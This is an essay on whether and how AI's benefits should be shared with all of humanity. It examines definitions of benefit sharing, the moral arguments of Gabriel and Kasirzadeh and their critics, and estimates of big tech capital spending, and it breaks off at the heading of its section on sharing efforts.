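# Sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity: the case for it, the effort it gets, and the institutions that could do it

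## What it means for AI to benefit everyone

The goal that AI should benefit all of humanity appears in the mission statements of AI companies, in principles signed by thousands of researchers and others, and in the speeches of United Nations officials. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". At the opening of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global mechanism to ensure that AI benefits everyone. He also wanted greater access for the billions of people AI has not reached, as Xinhua reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

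People who agree that AI should benefit everyone can disagree widely about what that means. Someone who mainly wants AI to be safe and someone who wants its profits to go to the poor could both support the goal, but they would spend money on quite different things.

### Advanced AI, capability work and benefit sharing

Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the present frontier that can do a large share of the work that people now do for a wage. That is a lower bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

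In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) restrict their argument for universal benefit to technologies that profoundly affect many parts of life and could create enormous value if distributed and used well. They have in mind general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, which spread through a whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. They concede that AI might yet fall short of this standard, in which case their claim may not apply to it.

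Capability work is research, engineering and investment meant to make AI systems able to do more. Examples include new training methods and data centres for training larger models. Some work is hard to classify. Research that makes a finished model cheaper to run lets poorer people use it, but general gains in computing efficiency also help companies build the next, stronger model sooner. Much of the industry's spending has both effects, so it is hard to calculate how much goes towards each.

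The most useful definition of benefit sharing comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's benefits for a country's economy or its wider society. The word "efforts" excludes diffusion, the spread of a technology through markets and imitation. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise distinguishes resources that cross borders passively, through markets, from resources that somebody deliberately sends. Diffusion may be enough by itself, and the first challenge Dennis and colleagues list is that a special scheme is redundant if most people come to use AI or profit from faster growth anyway.

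Cullen O'Keefe (2020), who then worked at OpenAI, was interested only in benefits that profit-seeking firms would probably not supply by default. In *AI Benefits Post 1*, he gave reasons to expect such gaps. A firm may be unable to charge for most of the good its product does, as with AI that helps slow climate change. Buyers may undervalue a product because they misjudge what it would do for them. And firms follow willingness to pay, so a small comfort for rich customers can attract more investment than something that would transform the lives of poor people.

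The two definitions differ on whether motive matters. O'Keefe's depends on the motive for an activity, so a profit-making company qualifies when it acts charitably. Dennis and colleagues also include governments that share AI to win allies or export markets. A US government loan that helps a poor country buy American AI is benefit sharing by their definition, but it is doubtful that it meets his. Their broader definition is better for studying what people receive, since a clinic can use the software whatever the lender's motive. However, it also makes a large total of "benefit sharing" weak evidence of generosity.

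### Four goals under one phrase

"AI should benefit everyone" can mean that AI harms nobody, that everyone may use it, that everyone gains materially, or that everyone gains equally. A material benefit is a good, service or sum of money that a person actually receives. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend the claim to material benefit, and they say that an opportunity to benefit, or the mere absence of obstacles, is not enough. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in governing AI and from the control of its risks, though they think both probably matter too.

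Suppose a company builds an AI doctor that runs on an ordinary smartphone and costs ten cents a consultation. A village in the same country has no electricity and is a day's walk from the nearest clinic.

The health ministry begins by testing the AI doctor for dangerous advice, and keeps it off the market until it passes. At this stage it neither harms nor helps anyone in the village. Next the company makes the service free and opens it to every phone in the country. Every villager is now allowed to use it, but no one there can charge a phone, so the number of consultations in the village doesn't change. Then a charity puts a solar panel on the school roof and pays a nurse to sit there two days a week with a phone and a box of basic medicines. A child with pneumonia gets antibiotics, which is a clear material gain. Everyone has now gained, but very unequally, because richer patients in the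 capital pay for a version that monitors them day and night, and the company's founders have become billionaires.

Meeting one of these goals does not guarantee meeting the others. People can benefit from an AI system they aren't allowed to use. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of AI for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research have much use for such a tool, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A small number of approved users could run it under controls while the medicines go to anyone who needs them. Benefits can also be equal when nobody gains. If the ministry banned the AI doctor outright, neither the villagers nor the patients in the capital would benefit from it.

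The village is invented, but its problem is common. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and they cite a study that found internet access was 47% in the region's towns and 12% in its countryside. Price is also an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which is at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, so the average person there could subscribe in principle but could not realistically afford to.

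Official statements tend to mix the goals. In the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June, "democratization" concerns the concentration of power, "empowerment" concerns what people can do with AI, and "resilience" concerns new risks. Under "universal prosperity", the company wants a future in which everyone "can have an excellent life", but "can" leaves open whether the opportunity alone would be enough. Guterres, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, urged governments and companies to make sure that AI benefits all countries, as Global Issues reported in *Guterres* (2026). Benefiting every country is different from benefiting every person, because national income can rise while a village gets nothing.

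The slogan "democratising AI" also has several meanings. Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use it to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, wider distribution of its profits or wider control over decisions about it. These goals can conflict. For example, a public with real control might vote to restrict who may use a dangerous system. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access is not good in itself, and that its value depends on the interests of the people it affects.

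### What there is to share

Dennis and colleagues group the proposals by what would be shared: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money.

The resources are compute (the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI), skilled people, data, and information about training methods. A government or company can share them by funding courses or time on its data centres, or by releasing datasets. This gives developers in poorer countries more independence, because they can build for local languages, diseases and crops without waiting for a foreign company to take an interest. But each resource is of little use without the others, and skilled people often leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022. These are also the resources that leading states most want to keep from rivals,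 and a malicious group could use them to build something harmful.

Access to AI spares the recipient the cost of building a system. It can come through an app, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model, or a model that anyone may download. The choice affects safety because a company can restrict or cut off a service that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The company's control is also a drawback for recipients, because a health service that depends on a foreign AI doctor also depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government.

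Money could come from company profits or from taxes. Under a windfall clause, for instance, a company promises to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Recipients can spend the money on AI or on something they need more, which in the invented village might well be the solar panel. But shareholders may object, taxpayers may prefer to spend at home, and someone has to decide whether to pay governments or individuals. Cash alone also does little to give a country a role in developing AI.

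The three options therefore serve different purposes, and Dennis and colleagues expect any thorough scheme to combine them. They add that poor infrastructure limits all three, including money, because people can do less with what they receive.

### Benefits, alignment and "AI for good"

Alignment, a large field of AI safety research, aims to make a system do what its operators or users intend. O'Keefe argued in *AI Benefits Post 2* (2020) that success at alignment would not by itself make AI beneficial. He used Iason Gabriel's list of six things that alignment might mean. An aligned system might follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences revealed by the person's behaviour, or the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed. It might instead serve the person's real interests, or do what it morally ought to do. O'Keefe pointed out that an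 aligned system is beneficial by definition only in the moral sense. The other five senses tie the system to the wishes or welfare of particular people, and serving those people may not benefit anyone else.

The AI doctor could be perfectly aligned in the ordinary sense and still turn the villagers away if its owner had told it to see only paying customers. O'Keefe also allows that a system can do good without being well aligned, though alignment might help. So a company's spending on alignment, however worthwhile, is not spending on benefit sharing.

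The two aims can still affect each other. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, argued in 2017 that people are more likely to misuse AI in violent and unequal societies. If so, spreading prosperity would be part of making AI safe. He offered this as an opinion, and it is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave with AI, and the two aims would remain conceptually distinct even if it were true.

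"AI for good" usually refers to projects that apply a particular technique to a particular social problem, such as language software for schools. O'Keefe thought these projects generally beneficial, but he focused on how an AI company should choose among them over the long run, when nobody can yet foresee what its systems will be able to do. He proposed human wellbeing as the main objective. This objective already favours the poor, because an extra dollar probably adds more to a poor person's wellbeing than to a rich person's. His secondary aims were fairness, respect for people's autonomy, democratic decision-making and modesty about predictions.

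In practice, the distinction between a strategy and a project is less clear than the one between benefits and alignment. A single programme that brings AI diagnosis to remote villages counts as benefit sharing under Dennis and colleagues' definition, even if it isn't part of a larger plan.

### How the goal entered AI policy

OpenAI had adopted a version of the goal by 2016. As a charity, it must describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the US tax authority can hold it to that description. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects these descriptions. The earliest, for 2016, included the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". By the 2024 return, only one sentence remained, with the aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A *Fortune* report on the new wording (Gioino, 2026) focused on the removal of any mention of safety.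 The new wording also loosened the standard for distribution, since a tiny gain for each person would satisfy it even if the benefits were shared very unevenly.

A broader group of researchers took up the goal in January 2017 at a conference at Asilomar, in California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff drew up a list of principles from earlier reports and revised it after surveying the participants. At the meeting, small groups debated the wording, and the staff then polled everyone on each version. Twenty-three principles won the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's account, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

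Two of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern distribution. The Shared Benefit principle is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." The Shared Prosperity principle is that the wealth AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Separate principles cover safety and value alignment. The last principle, on the common good, applies an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to superintelligence.

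*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene read the Shared Benefit principle as a message to whoever builds advanced AI first: "It's not yours." It also records some doubts. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to cover people regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that the phrase "as many people as possible" could permit serious harm to a few for the sake of the many. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* objects that people can all gain without gaining equally, so subsistence payments to those who lose their jobs to AI, alongside enormous wealth for others, might satisfy both principles. That objection seems right as a reading of the text, since neither principle sets a minimum. This vagueness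 may help explain how they won 90% support.

The language then appeared in company and government documents. Google DeepMind adopted the mission to "ensure AI benefits everyone". California's legislature backed all 23 Asilomar principles in a resolution introduced in 2023, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*. The same year, the Chinese government named "shared benefits" as a fundamental principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General made the case for sharing AI's benefits in both Geneva and Shanghai within two weeks.

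None of these documents settles whether the goal is a duty or an aspiration. The subject raises three questions, each needing a different kind of evidence. Do people everywhere have a claim to benefit from advanced AI, and if so, against whom? Is the present effort too small, given how much the goal matters and how much effort goes into capability work? Which institutions or policies would get a material benefit to someone in a village without electricity? An answer to one question doesn't determine the answers to the others. For example, a person can accept the claim and expect markets to meet it, or reject the claim and still favour sharing because it wins allies.

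## Moral arguments for and against a universal claim

In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh published the fullest version of the moral case so far. They argue that advanced technologies "belong to the world", meaning that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of these technologies, including people who did nothing to help make them. They call this the Central Claim. Both work at Google DeepMind, which would be among the companies with duties if the claim is right, and they write that the views are their own.

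In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and forceps became standard only after a Flemish surgeon demonstrated his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Most people would blame the Chamberlens, but it is harder to say what they did wrong, since they had made the forceps themselves and took nothing from the women who died for lack of them.

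Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments and regard none of them as conclusive alone. They think the five together show that everyone is owed "something significant", unless weightier considerations override this. But arguments that cover different people and justify different amounts can't simply be combined into a claim for everyone. If one shows that poor people are owed medicine, and another that miners and teachers are owed a return on their work, it doesn't follow that everybody is owed something substantial. So it matters whom each argument covers, and whether people still have a claim once they have enough.

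### Human rights and essential goods

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits" (Article 27). Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought countries needed access to science in order to develop. The French jurist René Cassin, who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind. The same article protects the "moral and material interests" of people who produce scientific work, so the right does not entitle others to take inventions without compensating the inventors. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, repeats the right and obliges governments to take steps to spread science.

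Besides Article 27, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to the things that a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, education and shelter. They add that those who can help have a duty towards people who lack them. When a technology is the only way to meet such a need, as a drug may be in an epidemic, they argue that the urgency of the need can override the owner's wish to keep exclusive control. They would extend this to cases where a technology is the best feasible way but not the only one. Mobile phones, for example, have helped people in poor countries to earn a living, get information and call for help, without the overheads of an aid programme.

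They say that AI does not yet meet the stricter condition for most of its uses. They expect that this could change, partly because what a right includes depends on what is possible at the time. If AI one day makes good diagnosis cheap everywhere, a country whose citizens still go without it might be violating their right to health, whereas today the lack would only reflect the country's poverty.

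This argument covers every human being, but it gives no further claim to people whose basic needs are already met. It also supports a claim to have those needs met by whatever means, which is not quite a claim to AI. In the last section's invented village, the sick child's right to health was a claim to the nurse, the antibiotics and the solar panel at least as much as to the software. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology can often bypass the institutions that block other kinds of help. This is sometimes true, but it has to be shown case by case. If a health ministry could save more children with vaccines than with AI, this argument would give it no reason to choose AI.

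### Beneficence and the cost of sharing

Beneficence, the general duty to do good, has no such cap. Its most demanding form is act consequentialism, the theory that each of us must always do whatever would have the best overall results. If that theory is true and AI could give everyone a high standard of living, then it is seriously wrong for people to keep the gains to themselves.

Many philosophers reject the theory because they find it too demanding. It seems to require an engineer to give away her salary until giving any more would hurt her as much as it helped someone else. Critics also object that it permits serious harm to some people for the sake of others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker principle instead, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good when we can do it with little sacrifice.

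An obvious objection is that advanced AI takes a great deal of money and effort to build. They respond that the sacrifice should be judged relative to the benefit, and that sharing is a minor sacrifice compared with the gains for billions of people. But this takes away much of the weaker principle's advantage, which was that it demanded less. Losing a leg is minor compared with a thousand deaths, yet nobody would call it a small sacrifice, and a principle that required it would be about as demanding as the theory they set aside. They acknowledge that some philosophers also consider the absolute size of the sacrifice, and they leave that dispute open.

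A better answer to the objection that sharing demands too much is that the absolute cost might also be small. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) made the economy vastly larger, a tiny fraction of the new wealth could make everyone much better off. Even people who care only slightly about strangers could then afford to be generous.

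The argument is even stronger if, as O'Keefe thought likely, an extra dollar does more good for the poor than for the rich. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it does about 100 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $100,000.

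Suppose that AI adds $100 trillion a year to the world's income, and that the people who receive it give up 1% of it. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is $125 each, which raises the income of someone living on $1,000 a year by 12.5%. On the logarithmic scale, that person gains about 0.118, while a donor whose whole income came from AI loses about 0.010.

The result depends heavily on the size of the windfall. If AI added only $1 trillion a year, the same 1% would come to $1.25 per person. By the same arithmetic, sending the money only to poor people would do more good than sending it to everyone, and giving up 10% would do more good than giving up 1%. If nothing else mattered, transfers would keep doing good until all incomes were equal. In practice they would have to stop earlier, because people would have less reason to build anything.

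Beneficence also does not fully support the Central Claim, because a duty to do good is not always owed to anyone in particular. A charity that buys malaria nets instead of schoolbooks has not wronged the pupils, even though the books would have helped them. So beneficence gives AI companies a strong reason to share, but it is less clear that it gives each person a claim to a share.

Bostrom had earlier proposed a common good principle in *Superintelligence* (2014), under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argued that everyone would be exposed to the risks of superintelligence, so it is only fair that everyone share in the gains. He thought companies could adopt the principle early, for instance through a windfall clause, while the profits were still hypothetical and the promise cost them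 little.

### The lottery of birth and the claims of nations

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. They add that people with good fortune have a responsibility to reduce such unfairness, and that technology is a powerful means of doing so, since access to steam power and electricity did much to determine which countries became rich.

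The argument does not depend on who caused global inequality, and the claim it supports doesn't end when people escape poverty. But because the argument is comparative, it gives a claim only to people who have had worse luck than others. A well-paid Norwegian is not one of them and, if anything, is among those who owe something. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the argument as global in scope. The duties and comparisons are global, but the argument doesn't show that every person is entitled to benefit.

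Critics can also ask why the remedy should be AI rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that rich countries are not transferring enough money, so those who control technology should use the means they have. Other critics accept that the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that this alone obliges anyone to act. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly reject this objection. They argue that people treat fairness as a weighty reason in ordinary life, and that it need not be the only source of duties of justice.

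The philosopher David Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, argued against the idea that people of similar talent and motivation should have equivalent opportunities whatever society they belong to. One difficulty is comparing opportunities between societies. Suppose AI gives one country excellent tutors and another excellent doctors. To say which country's children have better opportunities, someone must weigh education against health, and Miller thinks there is no neutral way to do this across cultures.

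He also argued that a systematic pursuit of equal opportunity would leave no room for national self-determination. For example, one of two equally rich countries might spend its AI revenue on schools while the other cuts taxes, and a generation later their children would have unequal prospects. If the first country then had to make up the difference, neither electorate would really have been able to decide its own future.

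Defenders of global equality usually answer that nationality is "morally arbitrary", since nobody chooses it. Miller, replying to the philosopher Nils Holtug in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, called this question-begging, because it assumes the point in dispute, that nationality should make no difference to what people owe each other. His objection seems right, since nobody chooses their parents either, and parents still owe their own children more than they owe other people's. But parents must also help a stranger's child who is drowning, and people with special duties to fellow citizens likewise still have some duties to foreigners.

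Miller believes that justice requires a minimum for everyone in the world, though not equality. Holtug's *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011) objects that such a minimum shows too little concern for people who are above it but still worse off than others. Miller does see one danger in extreme inequality: it is likely to produce great inequalities of power. This concession is important for AI, because a country that depends on foreign AI for its hospitals and schools may be well above any minimum and still have little control over its own affairs.

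### Shared knowledge and the maker's title

Today's AI rests on binary logic and algebra that Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, and on a great deal of publicly funded research since. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and draw two arguments from it. The first is that science is a cooperative practice, so people who use shared knowledge should contribute something back. A company whose research would be dangerous to publish can contribute useful services instead. The second is that many people alive today contribute to AI, including miners, teachers, transport workers, taxpayers and the people whose writing ends up in training data, and in fairness they should get something for it beyond whatever they were paid, if anything.

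Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the classic libertarian attack on this kind of reasoning. Nozick imagined that your neighbours find a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, one day each. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed it. Nozick thought you would not have to give up a day when your turn came, because you might have preferred no entertainment at all to that arrangement. Nor may somebody throw a book into your house and then demand payment. In the same way, he argued, the language and institutions we inherit from long-forgotten people do not leave us with a "general floating debt" for society to collect.

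Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI companies, unlike the neighbour listening passively at the window, seek out public knowledge and use it on an industrial scale to make money. That difference may not be enough to put them in debt to the public. A novelist who researches a bestseller in a free library also uses public knowledge actively and for profit, and most people would think she owes the public her taxes and perhaps some gratitude. A company that uses Boole's algebra also leaves it just as available to everyone else.

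Nozick held that whoever makes something, having bought or contracted for the other resources that went into it, is entitled to it, and that no question then remains about how to distribute it. His example was a medical researcher who synthesises a drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients who can't pay are no worse off than if he had made nothing. By that standard, the Chamberlens did nobody an injustice, and neither does an AI company that charges what it likes.

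The conditions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* are less favourable to AI companies than this example suggests. To own what it makes, a maker must have bought or contracted for the resources that other people held. If a company trained its model on other people's writing without permission, its title to the model is doubtful under Nozick's rule, though the remedy would go to those writers and not to all of humanity. Nozick also thought that patents should expire after roughly the time it would have taken someone else to make the same invention. If several companies are working towards the same kind of system, that time could be very short.

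Nozick comes closest to supporting a payment to everyone in his treatment of pollution. He wrote that if society allows a polluting activity because its benefits outweigh its harms, those who benefit should compensate those who are harmed. Advanced AI imposes risks on people who never use it, so Bostrom's point about risk can also be made on libertarian premises. But it would justify only enough compensation to cover the risk, and that amount may be unrelated to the size of the profits. Nozick's view gives less support for compensating workers who lose their jobs to AI, because he did not count harm from ordinary competition as a violation of anyone's rights.

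Inventors have a good case for a return even if Nozick is wrong about exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh grant that effort and skill may earn a larger share, that Article 27 protects it, and that people will invest less if they can't expect one. But they ask how one person making something could oblige everyone else to leave it alone, when others may have contributed to it or may badly need it. They deny only that anyone may keep all the benefits. Most businesses already live with this compromise, since innovators generally keep only part of the value they create.

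Nozick objected most deeply to compulsion. Late in life he held that a society should force people only to respect one another's negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked or robbed. He regarded such respect as just the first of several layers of ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. A libertarian can therefore say that the Chamberlens behaved badly, and that an AI company that hoarded a cure would too, while denying that a government may force either to share.

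Even if AI companies owe a debt for shared knowledge, they may not owe it to everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the cases of farmers, young children and people on remote islands, who seem to have contributed little or nothing to AI. They answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical course is to ensure that everyone benefits. Nozick doubted that contributions are so hard to separate, since firms need some idea of who produces what to offer sensible incentives. He was thinking of paid work, and his point applies less to a schoolteacher whose pupil later designs chips. Still, the difficulty of tracing contributions is a weak basis for a moral entitlement, and it is the only reason this argument gives for including the islanders.

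Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that common ownership of the Earth might fill this gap. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that uncultivated land is the common property of the human race. If he was right, people who use up natural resources owe everyone else something in return, including infants and islanders.

Catholic social teaching offers a religious argument for sharing the benefits of AI widely. Its latest major statement, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII defended both private property and the rights of workers. This tradition holds that God intended the goods of the Earth for everybody. Private ownership is legitimate, but owners must consider the needs of others when they use what they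 have. A company could therefore own an AI model and profit from it, but it would do wrong if it let only rich people benefit.

Common ownership has the great advantage of covering everyone, but in its secular form it may not yield much. Nozick cited an estimate by David Friedman that unimproved land and raw materials accounted for at most 5% of US national income. AI companies use land, water, metals and a lot of energy, but most of the value of their products probably comes from design and skilled work, so a charge on natural resources would capture little of it. The religious principle is broader because it applies to goods in general, but a government would struggle to base a tax on a premise that many of its citizens don't share.

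### A world economy without a world state

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) started much of the modern debate about justice between countries, although Rawls was mainly concerned with justice inside one society. He held that a society's main institutions must divide wealth and opportunity in a way that all its members could accept. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy needs the same kind of justification because it involves cooperation on a huge scale, has rules backed by sanctions, and shapes the lives of people who never agreed to it.

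They then argue that the global economic system fails the test. Trade rules often shelter industries in rich countries, rulers can sell their country's natural resources and keep the money, and multinational companies frequently escape liability for what they do abroad. About 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children are stunted. Technology companies profit from this system and can offset some of its effects, so they share responsibility for fixing it.

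On this argument, people whom the rules harm have a strong claim, while a banker in Geneva who benefits from them has a weaker one. The claim would end if the rules became fair.

In an influential 2005 article, Thomas Nagel denied that justice in this full sense extends beyond the state. He contrasted cosmopolitan theories, which apply justice to relations between human beings everywhere, with political theories, which he favoured. On a political theory, human rights apply to everyone but economic and social rights apply only within states, according to *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes. Nagel argued that a state forces its citizens to obey and makes its laws in their name, so it owes each of them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. Trade agreements, by contrast, are bargains between governments. No authority makes laws in the name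 of a Kenyan and a Dane together, so on Nagel's view nobody owes them a justification for the gap between their incomes.

He still accepted that the Dane owes a minimal concern to anyone, the Kenyan included, if they are threatened by starvation or by early death from easily preventable disease. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him on this to support their argument from human rights.

Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, replied to Nagel that global justice does not require a global state. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization already make rules with large effects on people's lives. Those rules can create demands that go beyond humanitarian aid, even if they are weaker than the demands fellow citizens can make on each other. This middle position is the most plausible of the three, because a poor country can hardly opt out of world trade. For AI, however, it applies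 most directly to the rules themselves, such as those on who may buy advanced chips and how far patents extend, and is less obviously a reason for one company to hand over part of its income.

### How much, and from whom

A decent minimum for everyone has by far the widest support. Human rights, a modest duty to help at small cost, Nagel's humanitarian concern and Miller's account of global justice all lead to it. Libertarians can recommend it as long as nobody is forced to pay. People who disagree about most other questions in political philosophy could agree that someone ought to save a child's life if AI makes it cheap to do so.

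The Central Claim is broader because it also covers people who already have enough. The best arguments for including them are based on shared knowledge, common ownership and exposure to risk, but none of these establishes how much they are owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about the amount. The claim to "something significant" is therefore well supported for poor people but much less so for an engineer in Zurich, who might be owed only a small dividend, or nothing beyond the benefit she already gets from using AI products.

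The case for equal shares is weaker still. Luck egalitarianism and the logarithmic relation between income and wellbeing both support equality, but national self-determination, the inventor's claim to a return and the need for incentives count against it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that everyone can be owed something while some people are owed more than others, and they don't ask for equality.

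There are two accounts of who has the duty to secure human rights. On the first, the duty falls on a person's own government. If that government fails, the duty passes to richer states or to whoever else is able to help, which may include AI companies. On the second, companies and individuals have the duty from the start. They have some choice about how to fulfil it, but may have to do more than their fair share when others do nothing. AI companies have some responsibility on both accounts.

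A bank with the same profits as an AI company could buy just as many vaccines, so ability to pay does not give AI companies a special duty. Unlike the bank, however, AI companies decide who can use their systems and at what price, draw heavily on public knowledge, and expose other people to new risks. These differences most directly support duties to make AI cheaply available where it would meet basic needs, and to accept taxes or rules that compensate the public for the risks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that ordinary sales can fulfill the duty to share where price doesn't keep people from using the product. That position benefits companies like their employer, although they doubt that markets alone would be enough.

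Nagel and Miller both allow governments to put their own citizens first, so the United States could reasonably spend most of its tax revenue from AI at home. But the companies that make advanced AI are concentrated in a few countries, and the government of Malawi can tax very little of their profits, however much it owes its own people. If people above the humanitarian minimum can claim a share of AI's gains only from their own state, most of the world will depend on states that have little to share.

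## Counting the money and work spent on sharing benefits and on capability

Several prominent people think the world is doing far too little to meet any duty it has to share AI's benefits. In February 2026, Guterres warned in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that without investment many countries "will be logged out of the AI age". He asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, and said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want more investment in the infrastructure that people in poorer regions need to run AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a broader complaint in Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* that many of the problems advanced AI could raise for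 society had received "almost no attention", including what people use early systems for and whether safety nets could cope with mass unemployment.

Apart from Guterres's one ratio, none of them compares what people spend on sharing with what they spend on capability.

### What counts as effort

"Public effort" can mean what governments spend, or anything people do for the public good. Foreign aid counts in both senses, but grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, count only in the broader one. The narrower sense suits a voter who wants to know what her taxes pay for, but it leaves out most spending on capability work, which comes from private investors. Governments also spend little on developing smartphones, yet few people would call smartphones neglected. It is fairer to count money from any source for both benefit sharing and capability work.

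A harder problem is that much of the money pays for both capability and benefit sharing, as it does in research that makes models cheaper to run. A company that builds a better medical model has done capability work, and if clinics in poor countries get the model free, it has also shared benefits. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, offered 10,000 scientists around the world free access to start with. That widens access and may speed up research, but it is also a good way to find customers.

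Under Dennis and colleagues' definition, a free chatbot offered mainly to attract subscribers is diffusion, not benefit sharing, even though its users benefit just as much. If such a chatbot were worth $20 a year to each of 500 million people, they would gain $10 billion a year, several times the UN fund's target. A count of deliberate sharing can show how hard people are trying to share benefits, but it leaves out most of what users currently get from AI.

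### The capability side

Charles Fitzgerald has tracked the capital spending of large technology companies for a decade on his website, Platformonomics. His *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the combined 2025 spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $416 billion, 66% more than the year before. Amazon spent $134.7 billion, Microsoft $118 billion, Google $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies forecast a total of $720–740 billion for the year. They had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, and he thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely.

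Most of this money buys data centres and the equipment inside them, but not all of it pays for capability work. Amazon spent about $38 billion of its 2025 total outside its cloud business, on things such as warehouses and trucks. Google's data centres also run its search engine and YouTube. Much of the new computing power will run existing models for users, which doesn't make those models more capable. But the total for these four companies leaves out researchers' salaries and all spending by other companies.

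Spending totals also depend on the accounting. Bloomberg put the same four companies' 2025 spending at $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). That is $57 billion less than Fitzgerald's count, a gap 19 times what Guterres wants for his fund. Fitzgerald includes finance leases, under which a company pays for servers over their useful life, and these probably explain much of the difference. Microsoft's leases alone came to $29 billion. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reported a July estimate by the data firm FactSet that put the large cloud companies' 2026 spending near $800 billion, counting finance leases and customers' prepayments.

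AI developers also raise money directly from investors. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion in one round, at a valuation of $965 billion. This shouldn't be added to the data-centre total, because developers spend much of their money renting computers from the same large companies, and $15 billion of the round was money that big cloud companies had already promised to invest. Anthropic said it would use the money for safety research, more compute, and products and partnerships, but it didn't say how much would go to each. A full count would also include other developers' fundraising and governments' AI budgets. Those budgets would be hard to classify, since they can include anything from military systems to university research and grants for small businesses.

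### The sharing side

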